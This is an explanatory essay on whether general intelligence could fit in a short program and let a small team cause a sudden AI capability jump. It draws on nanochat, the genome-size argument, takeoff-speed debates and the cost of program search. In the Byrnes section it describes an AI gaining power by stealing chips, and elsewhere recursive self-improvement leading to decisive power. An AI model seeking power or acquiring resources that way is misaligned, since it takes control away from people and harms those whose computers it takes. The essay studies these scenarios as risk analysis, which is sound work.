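# Whether a short program for general intelligence would let a small team produce a sudden jump in AI capability

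## What does it mean to say that general intelligence could fit in a short program?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can learn and carry out the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Nobody knows how long an AGI program would have to be. Some researchers think its core, the procedure that turns experience into abilities, could be written in a few thousand or tens of thousands of lines, far fewer than a web browser has. The video-game programmer John Carmack told Dallas Innovates, in its *Exclusive Q&A*, that AGI would take "a few tens of thousands of lines of code" and that one person could write them.

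If Carmack is right, a small group might find the program and suddenly overtake the large companies. This possibility is part of a long-running debate over whether AI will advance gradually or in a sudden takeoff. A short program would also be easy to copy or steal. Both worries are based on the length of the program text, which is by far the smallest of the four things that make up a trained AI system.

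### Code, data, compute and weights

The codebase is the human-readable text that engineers write to train and run a system, and it includes the learning algorithm. Data is what the system learns from, which for a chatbot is mostly text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The weights are the numbers that the model acquires in training, and they hold most of its knowledge and abilities.

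In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released a complete miniature chatbot whose code is far smaller than its training data. Karpathy (2025), in *nanochat*, counts 8,304 lines in 44 files, about 334 kilobytes. The code covers every stage, from cutting text into tokens (fragments of about 4.8 characters on average) to serving the finished chatbot on a web page. The cheapest version trains in about four hours on eight rented H100 chips, for roughly $100. Its network has about 560 million weights, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *nanochat*. Karpathy's rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight gives about 11 billion tokens, or some 54 gigabytes of plain text.

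By a standard approximation, training takes about six operations per weight for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. With 560 million weights and 11.2 billion tokens, that comes to 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which agrees with the 4 × 10¹⁹ that Karpathy states. The resulting model is not very capable. Karpathy compares it to a kindergartener, and it scores 31.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%.

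DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek published in April 2026, is at the other end. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. The weights take up 865 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026). The same approximation, applied to the active weights, puts the training compute at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

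| | nanochat, $100 version | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,304 lines (0.33 MB) | longer, with custom chip-level routines | – |
| Data | 11 billion tokens (about 54 GB) | 33 trillion tokens (very roughly 160 TB) | about 3,000 |
| Training compute | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 10²⁵ FLOP | about 250,000 |
| Weights | 560 million (about 1.1 GB at two bytes each) | 1.6 trillion (865 GB) | about 3,000 |

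The 160-terabyte estimate is based on Karpathy's figure of 4.8 characters per token, and DeepSeek's tokens may well differ. Larger open models exist. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file. But NVIDIA lists the size of its training text as undisclosed, so Kimi K3 is a poorer example.

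Making a model bigger in nanochat takes almost no extra code. To train a version with 1.9 billion weights on 38 billion tokens, for about $800, Karpathy mostly raised the setting for the network's depth. But models need much more code well before they reach DeepSeek's scale. *DeepSeek-V4* describes routines that overlap calculation with communication between chips, a training framework reworked to save memory, and a fault-tolerant service for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Much of this code exists only because the computation has to be spread over many machines. It is part of the codebase but not of the learning algorithm, which is usually what people mean when they expect a short program.

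Line counts also depend on what software is already installed. nanochat's 8,304 lines need PyTorch, a large public library that handles the underlying mathematics, to run. Carmack concedes that the thousands of lines of core logic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, also rely on a big supporting framework. Description length, the size of the shortest known specification of something, always depends on the language used and on what that language already provides.

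Nanochat's code also needs text to learn from, because without it the weights would stay at their random starting values. So the claim worth arguing about is that some short learning algorithm would produce general intelligence if someone ran it on enough data with enough compute. This claim leaves open how much data and compute would be enough.

### The argument from the genome

The main reason to believe such an algorithm exists is that evolution seems to have fit one into the human genome, which is small. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which is two bits, so the whole genome comes to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes, slightly less than the weights of Karpathy's kindergartener model.

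The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, compared this capacity with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. If the genome listed every connection between neurons, each entry would have to identify a target among 10¹¹ neurons, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The brain has around 10¹⁴ connections, so the list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. Even if the whole genome were used for this list, it would be too small by a factor of some 600,000. Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly too high. The genome of a very simple animal could hold such a list. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a full list of targets would take about 7 kilobytes.

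A human genome must therefore hold rules for growing a brain instead of a diagram of one. Zador calls this squeeze the genomic bottleneck. Short rules can have elaborate results, and Zador's example is the game of Go: "given the rules, find the network that plays as well as possible" is a one-line instruction, and it picks out a very complicated network. (Following the instruction is another matter, and takes a great deal of computation.)

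The genome argument allows for a longer program than its supporters tend to suggest. nanochat averages about 40 characters a line, and at that rate the genome's 775 megabytes would be some 19 million lines. Carmack puts the Chrome browser at 20 to 30 million lines, so the size of the genome alone is consistent with a program nearly as large as Chrome, which no single person could write. Carmack closes the gap by assuming that the brain's share of the DNA is about 40 megabytes and that even this share is loosely coded. Forty megabytes is still a million lines, so loose coding would have to account for another factor of thirty or more to reach a program one person could write. It may, since genomes certainly contain a lot that has nothing to do with intelligence. The marbled lungfish's genome, for example, is more than 40 times the size of ours. But that last factor is a judgement about biology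 and can't be calculated by counting base pairs.

The 775-megabyte limit also applies only to what a person inherits. It excludes the years of sight, sound and conversation that follow, and Zador points out that a child's total sensory input is very large, though hardly any of it is labeled. It also excludes the computation a brain does over decades of continuous activity, which has to be estimated separately. In the table's terms, the genome corresponds to the code, while a person's data, compute and weights all come later.

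The genome may also be short without containing a general learning algorithm at all, which is Zador's main subject. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider hunts from the start. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring, and that clever learning explains relatively little of it. On this account, evolution shapes the wiring over generations in an outer loop, and the animal learns during its life in an inner loop. When an artificial network starts from random weights, its training has to do the work of both loops.

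A later paper on the same idea, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, describes experiments that compress the weights of an artificial network into a much smaller "genome". The aim is for the network rebuilt from this genome to perform well before any training. A short description can therefore contain skills that need no training, as well as a way to learn others.

If Zador is right, the genome's 775 megabytes were refined over countless lives, and anyone writing the short program would have to rediscover their contents or compensate with more data and compute. Some evidence, however, favours a compact general core. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, which suggests that one basic circuit, repeated many times, serves quite different purposes. Both views are consistent with the size of the genome, so its size doesn't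 show which is right.

### Measuring a jump

The rest of the question is about better algorithms and bigger computers, so it helps to have a common unit for the two. Effective compute is

*E* = *A* × *C*

where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency: how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute, relative to some reference method. A method with *A* = 10 does with one unit of compute what the reference method does with ten. A team with a hundredth of its rival's compute can draw level if its method is a hundred times as efficient. *C* covers only the training run itself. The experiments that lead up to it use research compute, which needs a budget of its own.

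Training prices can fall without any rise in *A*, because hardware also gets cheaper. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy calculated that the cost of training a model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 had fallen from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware. OpenAI used 32 chips for 168 hours and Karpathy used eight for just over three, so chip-hours fell only about 220-fold. Each of Karpathy's chips also does several times as much arithmetic per hour as the older ones, so the gain in *A* is the 220-fold fall divided by that speedup.

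A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, usually measured in years of progress at the previous rate. If effective compute has been growing by a factor *g* each year and one idea suddenly multiplies it by *J*, the idea is worth log *J* / log *g* years. For example, if *g* were 2.5, a tenfold improvement would be worth about two and a half years, and a hundredfold improvement about five. The faster effective compute is already growing, the larger an improvement has to be to count as a discontinuity. If it were growing tenfold a year, the same tenfold improvement would be worth one year, and outsiders might barely notice it.

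The formula assumes that the old method would have matched the new one given enough compute. If a new algorithm can do something the old one could not do at any scale, *A* has no finite value for that ability, and one has to measure the jump in the ability itself.

A small team here means roughly one to a few dozen people with a budget of at most a few million dollars. Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, had raised $20 million, which is above that limit. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

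### Short, easy to find, cheap to run

A program's being short, being easy to find, and taking little compute to run are independent properties, but people who argue from short code often conflate them. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, but nobody can find it by searching. A program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible continuation would take perhaps a page of code, but no computer could finish running it. Chrome has millions of lines of code and runs on any laptop.

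Carmack makes all three claims in his interview. He uses the size of DNA to argue that the program could be short. He also feels that the field is "a half-dozen more insights away" from matching biological agents, and expects sufficient hardware to be fairly common within a decade. Either guess may be right, but the size of the genome isn't evidence for them. If anything, the genome suggests that discovery is hard, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce those 775 megabytes.

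nanochat is a useful check on the same confusion. It is short because Karpathy knew what to put in it. The techniques came out of other people's published work, including an earlier public project that had turned fast training into a competition, and 8,304 lines is the length of the answer once that work was done. It is cheap to run only at the level of a kindergartener.

The compute needed to train a model is separate from the compute needed to use it afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of text in context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs only 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed. This reduces the compute needed to use the finished model, but not the 10²⁵ operations of training. A small team that wrote its own short program would have to pay for its training run before it had anything to use.

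## How does the argument get from short code to a sudden jump?

A short program does not by itself put anyone ahead. nanochat is short and public, and nobody has used it to overtake OpenAI. To get from short code to a sudden jump, the argument needs six premises:

1. A simple core of general intelligence exists.
2. Current methods lack it.
3. A few people could find it.
4. It would run on hardware they can afford.
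5. Ability would rise steeply once it worked.
6. Others could not match it in time.

People use these premises to conclude that AI capability will jump, that a small team will cause the jump, and that the team (or its AI) will then be far more powerful than everyone else. Some of these conclusions can still be true if a premise is false.

| If this is false | What fails | What could still happen |
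|---|---|---|
| A simple core exists | All three conclusions, at least by this route | A large developer jumps ahead by other means, such as automating its research |
| Current methods lack it | The jump from a hidden insight, since every developer already has the core | Progress continues with more compute, more data and many small improvements |
| A few people could find it | The small team's part in the jump | A frontier developer finds the core and jumps |
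| They can afford the hardware | The small team's part, unless it finds a backer | The team sells or publishes its idea, and someone with a data centre uses it |
| Ability would rise steeply | The jump, and with it most of the team's power | The discovery starts a climb of several years, which rivals can watch and copy |
| Others could not match it in time | The team's lasting lead | Many groups jump at about the same time |

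The argument also needs all six premises to be true. Someone who gives each one a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together about a 12% chance. The worry about theft depends on fewer premises, because a short core that runs on cheap hardware would be worth stealing no matter who discovered it or how many people worked on it.

### The 2008 debate and the missing insight

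Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, argued for a sudden jump in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the kind of scenario Yudkowsky had in mind, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, using very little compute. (A superintelligent system works things out much better and faster than people do in essentially every field.) The system gets there by recursive self-improvement, redesigning itself so that each better version carries out the next redesign. Yudkowsky also argued from biology that a small genetic difference made humans vastly more capable than chimpanzees. A wiki article, *AI Takeoff*, traces this idea to the post *Hard Takeoff*.

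Hanson rejects the first premise. He thinks a system's ability comes from a large amount of accumulated content, such as facts, skills and methods, and that no single design idea can replace it. A team with a better design would still have to gather that content, much of which other people already have. Hanson also doubts that AGI will be a distinct product that somebody invents at a particular time and place.

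Language models have since provided some evidence for each side. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights are mostly content, as Hanson would expect. But a comparatively simple learning algorithm extracted that content from text, without anyone typing it in, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would expect. Hanson's point matters more for a small team, because the algorithm is of little use without all that text.

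The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose that one key insight eludes researchers for a long time while everything else a human-level AI needs keeps improving. When somebody finally has the insight, the other parts are already better than they need to be, and the system may go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between. Bostrom's formula for the speed of progress shows how:

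rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, weighted by how good they are at it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Recalcitrance is very high until someone finds the missing insight, and then it drops, so the same effort that had achieved little now achieves a great deal. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the same possibility, that one insight might turn "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into truly intelligent systems with no gradual progress in between.

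The formula works equally well for a large company and a small team, and it doesn't show that any insight is missing. Byrnes tries to give a reason to think one is.

### Byrnes's case for a new paradigm

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is the main source of human intelligence. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and there are dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. If one of these theories were correct and complete, someone could turn it into a simulation that learns to see, talk, do science and run a company. Existing simulations are far more limited, so at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

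Few people would deny that neuroscientists are missing something important about the cortex, but it is much less clear whether the missing part is simple. Byrnes argues that it is, citing the small genome and how little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Zador's examples of inborn behaviour suggest that the missing part is more complex.

The strongest part of Byrnes's case is that a general learner would not need to be re-engineered for each new task. Eight billion people have essentially the same brain design, and any of them can take up industrial design or learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control without researchers first adapting their brain to the task. Byrnes expects a single AGI design to pick up new work in the same way. On this view, most of what AI companies do today is extend their systems to one task after another, using huge amounts of compute and labour,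 because they lack the core.

The history of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, seems to contradict this, since they have improved over years, with enormous amounts of compute and the work of thousands of people. Byrnes answers that LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm, so their history is a poor guide to how the right kind would develop. LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Training makes a model write what people tend to write in the same situation. This gives it impressive abilities early on, but Byrnes expects progress to get much harder near the limit of what people already know.

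People learn from each other differently. If Bob says something that Alice doesn't understand, she will probably ask what he means rather than just repeat it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can also create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but an LLM trained on data with no grammatical language in it would never produce any.

Byrnes therefore prefers a comparison with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a system can't learn by imitating people, so most of the work goes into reaching the level of a skilled person, and going well beyond that takes little more. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like system would also be unimpressive until it was nearly finished, and that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario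 based on LLMs, the same step takes millions of person-years. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, but they would need more than 60,000 years to do a million.

Byrnes expects the gap to last at most two years in calendar time. There might be no gap if one training run passes both points within a week. Until then, the method would look like a niche research topic with a few enthusiasts. The jump doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes predicts a fast takeoff from low recalcitrance alone, with no extra effort going into AI research, whereas forecasts based on LLMs predict one by assuming that optimization power grows even faster than recalcitrance.

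One objection is that if such a valuable algorithm existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in very profitable technologies, but mentions a few ideas that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when Byrnes wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A simple answer can still take a long time to find, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to discover.

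The argument depends heavily on its second premise, that current methods lack the core. Byrnes expects that no LLM will ever found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Byrnes says outright that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, but also that *Foom & Doom 1* won't argue for this claim. A reader who thinks LLMs may scale to superintelligence has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

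Low hardware requirements also create a problem for the argument's last premise. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system would take something like one gaming graphics card, and concludes that tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it once they knew how. A team that wanted to stay ahead would therefore have to rely on secrecy, or on its AI gaining power before anyone else caught up. Byrnes expects early power to bring more power, since the first AI to steal some chips would be better equipped to steal the next ones. But this takes the argument well beyond short code, because it depends on the AI's goals and on how well other people defend their computers.

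### Why a worse version usually comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sides with Hanson for mostly different reasons. He disagrees with many of Hanson's detailed claims about messy systems with lots of parts, and his own argument doesn't depend on them. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first. He also argues that this weaker AGI would change the world almost as much. He concludes that weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time anyone has the real thing, so its owner won't have much of an advantage.

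Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

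In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the rule. They produced a jump because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. Christiano would find the case for a sudden jump in AI fairly persuasive if anyone had a similarly strong argument for it. Christiano responds to the suggestion that AGI depends on some "secret sauce" by asking "why?"

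In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replies to *Takeoff speeds*. He accepts that there will be a precursor but denies that it will be nearly as powerful. He argues that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. For example, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that simply flew 80% slower. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but not very useful. AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion-level Go program, added only a little to existing AI technology, yet broke the trend in Go performance. No earlier cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

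These examples show that ability can jump even when technology improves gradually. They don't show how often this happens, since Yudkowsky chose them because they involved jumps. They are also weaker evidence that a small team could produce a jump than that a large one could. Bitcoin started with a tiny group, perhaps one person, but DeepMind already belonged to Google when it built AlphaGo.

The two sides also measure different things. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow institutions to keep AI out of much of the economy, so growth stays ordinary until an AI is capable enough to ignore them. If he is right, world output could skip Christiano's four-year doubling even though AI improved smoothly, so checking for a jump in capability requires measuring capability directly.

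In a long exchange under Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, applies Christiano's argument to a brain-like method. Greenblatt accepts that a very different paradigm is possible, but argues that its early versions would be inefficient and that someone would first get them working on a very large cluster. On this view, a company with far more hardware would train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine an early version with LLMs, and its gains would then blend into the existing trend.

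Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core would make the work quick, either. A 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern LLM, yet it took years of research to get that far. Byrnes replies that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck, something that leaves the new method good enough to impress people but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes can't think of one. Once researchers understand the brain in outline, they will also have 100,000 neuroscience papers to consult about the details. Greenblatt suggests efficiency as the bottleneck. The first working version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and eliminating that excess would take a while.

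AlphaZero, Byrnes's own example, also suggests that the last stretch may take much more compute. Greenblatt estimates that tenfold more compute moves such a system up by two to four standard deviations of human Go skill. Going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would then take roughly 30 to 300 times the compute. But for AI in general, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. If that rate held for all 5.5 standard deviations, the increase would be 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000-fold. Unless it found a more efficient algorithm, a team that had reached skilled-human level on one graphics card would need the equivalent of almost 40,000 cards to get the rest of the way, which a frontier developer already has. So even if Byrnes is right about the core and how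 little compute it needs, the sudden jump might be made by whoever owns the data centres.

Byrnes's Go analogy has a similar difficulty. It compares LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that, on this comparison, LLMs would already be doing a substantial share of human work when the new paradigm overtook them, and that overtaking them would require vast computing resources, which a few people in a basement would not have.

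Another commenter argues that, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps, the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were useful individually, though one of them could still account for most of the value. But people copying a finished design needn't follow the order in which it evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, yet someone who rebuilds a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece goes in. This is a fair answer to the claim that useful partial versions *must* appear, but it leaves open which piece researchers will find last and whether the first working version will be any good.

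Large developers might also catch up quickly. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) points out that ChatGPT came five years after the invention of the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, and that companies spent most of that time scaling up. The big clusters now exist, so a frontier developer that believed in a new method could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. But Alexander also thinks these developers won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. That would give outsiders a head start until someone took their results seriously.

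In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel distinguishes sudden emergence, in which AGI appears abruptly, from an explosive aftermath, in which AGI improves abruptly once it exists. The older arguments tend to combine these two claims, but neither implies the other, and Garfinkel considers sudden emergence less likely. Recursive self-improvement is a reason to expect an explosive aftermath, but not a reason to expect the first AGI to appear abruptly, let alone in a small laboratory. Much of the 2008 case therefore doesn't bear on whether a small team could build AGI first. Byrnes's version does, because it concerns how the system first becomes capable.

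*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, discusses the "brain in a box" picture, in which something like a human mind appears in a world where AI has so far done little. LLMs have already made the second part of that picture obsolete. Byrnes accepts this, and expects the new system to arrive in a world where LLMs are cheap, widely used and taken for granted. The jump would therefore have to be a jump beyond LLMs, and the better they get, the more capable a small team's system would have to be.

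### Humans and chimpanzees

Even Christiano calls the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. The two lineages split only a few million years ago, so natural selection had time to add relatively few genes. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of our impact on the world. Yet a brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people was general enough to handle the physics, chemistry and metallurgy of a nuclear power plant. Yudkowsky concludes that some small changes open up many fields at once, and that AI researchers could stumble on one too.

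Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology. Chimpanzees didn't need science, and an individual ape gains little by passing on knowledge that helps the whole group generations later. Evolution doesn't select for future benefits, so a simple change that would have made apes much better at culture could go unused for millions of years. When the change finally came for other reasons, our ancestors' power over the world rose sharply because it hadn't been selected for before. AI developers, however, select for usefulness all the time. The AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would already be the product of a search for useful abilities, and Christiano thinks it would have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

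Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance because it explains why the human case might not apply to AI, but then assumes without separate evidence that AI progress will be smooth. His objection is partly fair, but Christiano's reply does remove a reason to expect a jump, and the burden of proof then falls on whoever predicts one.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examines the reply by asking why other animals never developed anything like human culture. He considers three possible main explanations. He gives a 45% chance to Christiano's, that selection neglected culture, 40% to culture being of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human, and 15% to culture being too complicated for an animal to acquire before that point. In either of the last two cases, the jump comes from the nature of intelligence, and AI developers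 could also encounter it.

The usefulness of copying could rise abruptly as accuracy improves. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The chain of copying then lasts 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average, counting the one that fails. At 90% accuracy it lasts 10 steps, at 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. An animal that got steadily better at copying would benefit little for a long time, and then its skills would begin to outlive their inventors and accumulate.

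Ngo also doubts that AI researchers will notice every simple, powerful change, and puts the chance that they will at 30%. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. If new ideas mainly help researchers to make better use of compute, an idea they overlook for ten years, while computers improve, produces a bigger jump than it would have at the start, but only for those who have the compute.

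One commenter under Ngo's essay thinks that as long as researchers keep judging their systems by usefulness, the systems should become more useful fairly steadily, even if the researchers search as clumsily as evolution did. To separate the two views, Ngo suggests a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect much smoother progress than in human history, while Ngo leans slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. Nobody can run the experiment, so this part of the disagreement may come down to intuition.

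Another reply is that human technology didn't come from the brain alone. People had modern brains for a very long time before anyone farmed, let alone built a reactor, and what changed in between was mostly what they could learn from each other. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe the Central Inuit, who lived in small groups and had a simple way of life even by Arctic standards. They still depended on sewn caribou-skin clothing, well-designed snow houses, and carved soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. Just making the clothes involved curing hides and producing needles and thread. A newcomer with an equally good brain could not expect to work all this out in a single winter.

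Culture may even have been the more important event. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a second evolutionary search that runs on many brains in parallel and keeps its results when any one of them dies. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that, because of culture, the human jump doesn't predict one in AI. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and each generation started again from the genes. Culture brought an enormous gain because it stopped such a large loss. AI developers have no comparable loss to stop, because they already train their systems on what people have written down.

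Defenders of the jump can answer that the brain had to be capable of culture in the first place, and that people then went from handaxes to rockets with the same brain. Byrnes cites the children in Nicaragua as evidence that people create culture as well as absorb it. But the children were a community, and later groups of pupils made the language more systematic, so the example still involves some cultural accumulation.

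Researchers still don't know how much of the human advantage came from the brain and how much from culture. Stout and Hecht (2017), who study the evolution of the brain and of toolmaking, write that researchers remain unsure how human culture arose, and that the comparative methods of evolutionary biology are poorly suited to explaining an event that happened only once. If most of the advantage came from culture, a small team's better learning algorithm would need access to everyone else's knowledge before it could do much, as would a gifted child born into a band of foragers. An AI can get a good deal of that knowledge by reading, but LLMs have already read it, so the new algorithm would have to get much more out of the same material than they do.

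## Is a short program easy to find?

A short program can be very hard to find, because the number of possible programs doubles with every extra bit. A 100-bit program, about a dozen characters of text, is one of roughly 10³⁰ candidates. Whether a few people could find the core of general intelligence depends less on its length than on how much they already know about it and how easily they can test a guess.

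### The cost of blind search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a way to search for a program that solves a problem when one knows only how to recognise a solution. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, so each extra bit halves a program's share (Hutter 2007, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). The searcher checks each output and discards any that isn't a solution.

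A single computer can do this by taking turns. It sets a total time *T*, runs every program of length *l* for up to 2⁻ˡ × *T* steps, then doubles *T* and starts again. A program that is *n* bits long and needs *t* steps can finish once *T* reaches 2ⁿ × *t*. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the factor, with the repeated passes included, as 2ⁿ⁺¹:

search time ≈ 2ⁿ⁺¹ × *t*

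For *n* = 100 the factor is 2.5 × 10³⁰. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the program needed only one operation, those chips together would finish the search in about four years. But testing a learning algorithm requires training something with it. If a test takes as much compute as nanochat's $100 version, 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the search would take 1.6 × 10²⁰ years, or about 12 billion times the age of the universe.

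A thousand-line program is much harder to find. At nanochat's average of 40 characters a line, it takes up 320,000 bits, so there are 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, a number with more than 96,000 digits. Code is repetitive, but even if compression shrank the program to a tenth of that length, there would still be about 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ candidates. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber remarks in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that factors beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense within this universe, and 500 bits is about a line and a half of code.

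Many different programs might work, but even a million equally good programs of the same length would make the search only a million times shorter, which is equivalent to cutting about 20 bits from the program's length. Hutter devised a search that takes less than five times as long as the best program, plus a fixed amount of time spent looking for proofs that candidate programs are correct and fast. Schmidhuber points out that this fixed amount may make the search just as impractical.

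No one can calculate the length of the shortest program for general intelligence. Any working program sets an upper limit, but Hutter notes that description length is not computable, so no general procedure can confirm that a shorter program doesn't exist. Failing to find a short program is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

### What prior knowledge supplies

People routinely write 1,000-line programs, so they don't search blindly. Hutter's guide includes a measure of what they have to work out themselves. This conditional complexity, *K*(*x*|*y*), is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when *y* is already available. For nanochat, *y* included PyTorch and the published techniques that Karpathy drew on.

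Schmidhuber describes this knowledge as a probability *P* that the searcher assigns to each program before starting. The search time is then about *t*/*P*, and blind search is the special case where *P* depends only on the program's length. A programmer assigns almost no probability to code that won't run, and a high probability to programs that combine familiar components sensibly.

Schmidhuber's own system, OOPS, improves its probabilities by reusing earlier solutions. It first learned to write strings of *k* ones followed by *k* twos, for *k* up to 30, which took about 0.3 days on an ordinary PC. Within a few more days it had a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for up to 30 disks. The 30-disk solution takes more than a billion moves. Reusing what it had learned from the first task made the search 1,000 times faster. A speedup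 of that size offsets only about ten bits of program length, so finding a long program would require a far larger one.

Much of this help comes from testing parts separately. Suppose each of the half-dozen insights that Carmack thinks are missing is one of 1,000 plausible ideas. If each insight improves a system on its own, researchers need at most 6,000 tests, which would cost $600,000 at $100 each. But if nothing improves until all six are in place, they might have to test as many as 1,000⁶, or 10¹⁸, combinations.

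This is a problem for the argument for a sudden jump. The jump is largest when partial versions are nearly useless, as in Yudkowsky's example of a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights. But that is also when a small team would find the search hardest, because it would learn very little from its failures. If partial versions are useful, the search is feasible, but other people can see the progress and join in. Byrnes's solution is to get the missing knowledge from neuroscience, but that knowledge would have to be quite specific. Narrowing each of the six choices to ten candidates still leaves a million combinations, while narrowing each to three leaves 729.

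The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, shows that a short answer can be hard to find. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. According to the conjecture, if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that the company's model Claude Fable had found. Its three formulas fit in fewer than 100 characters.

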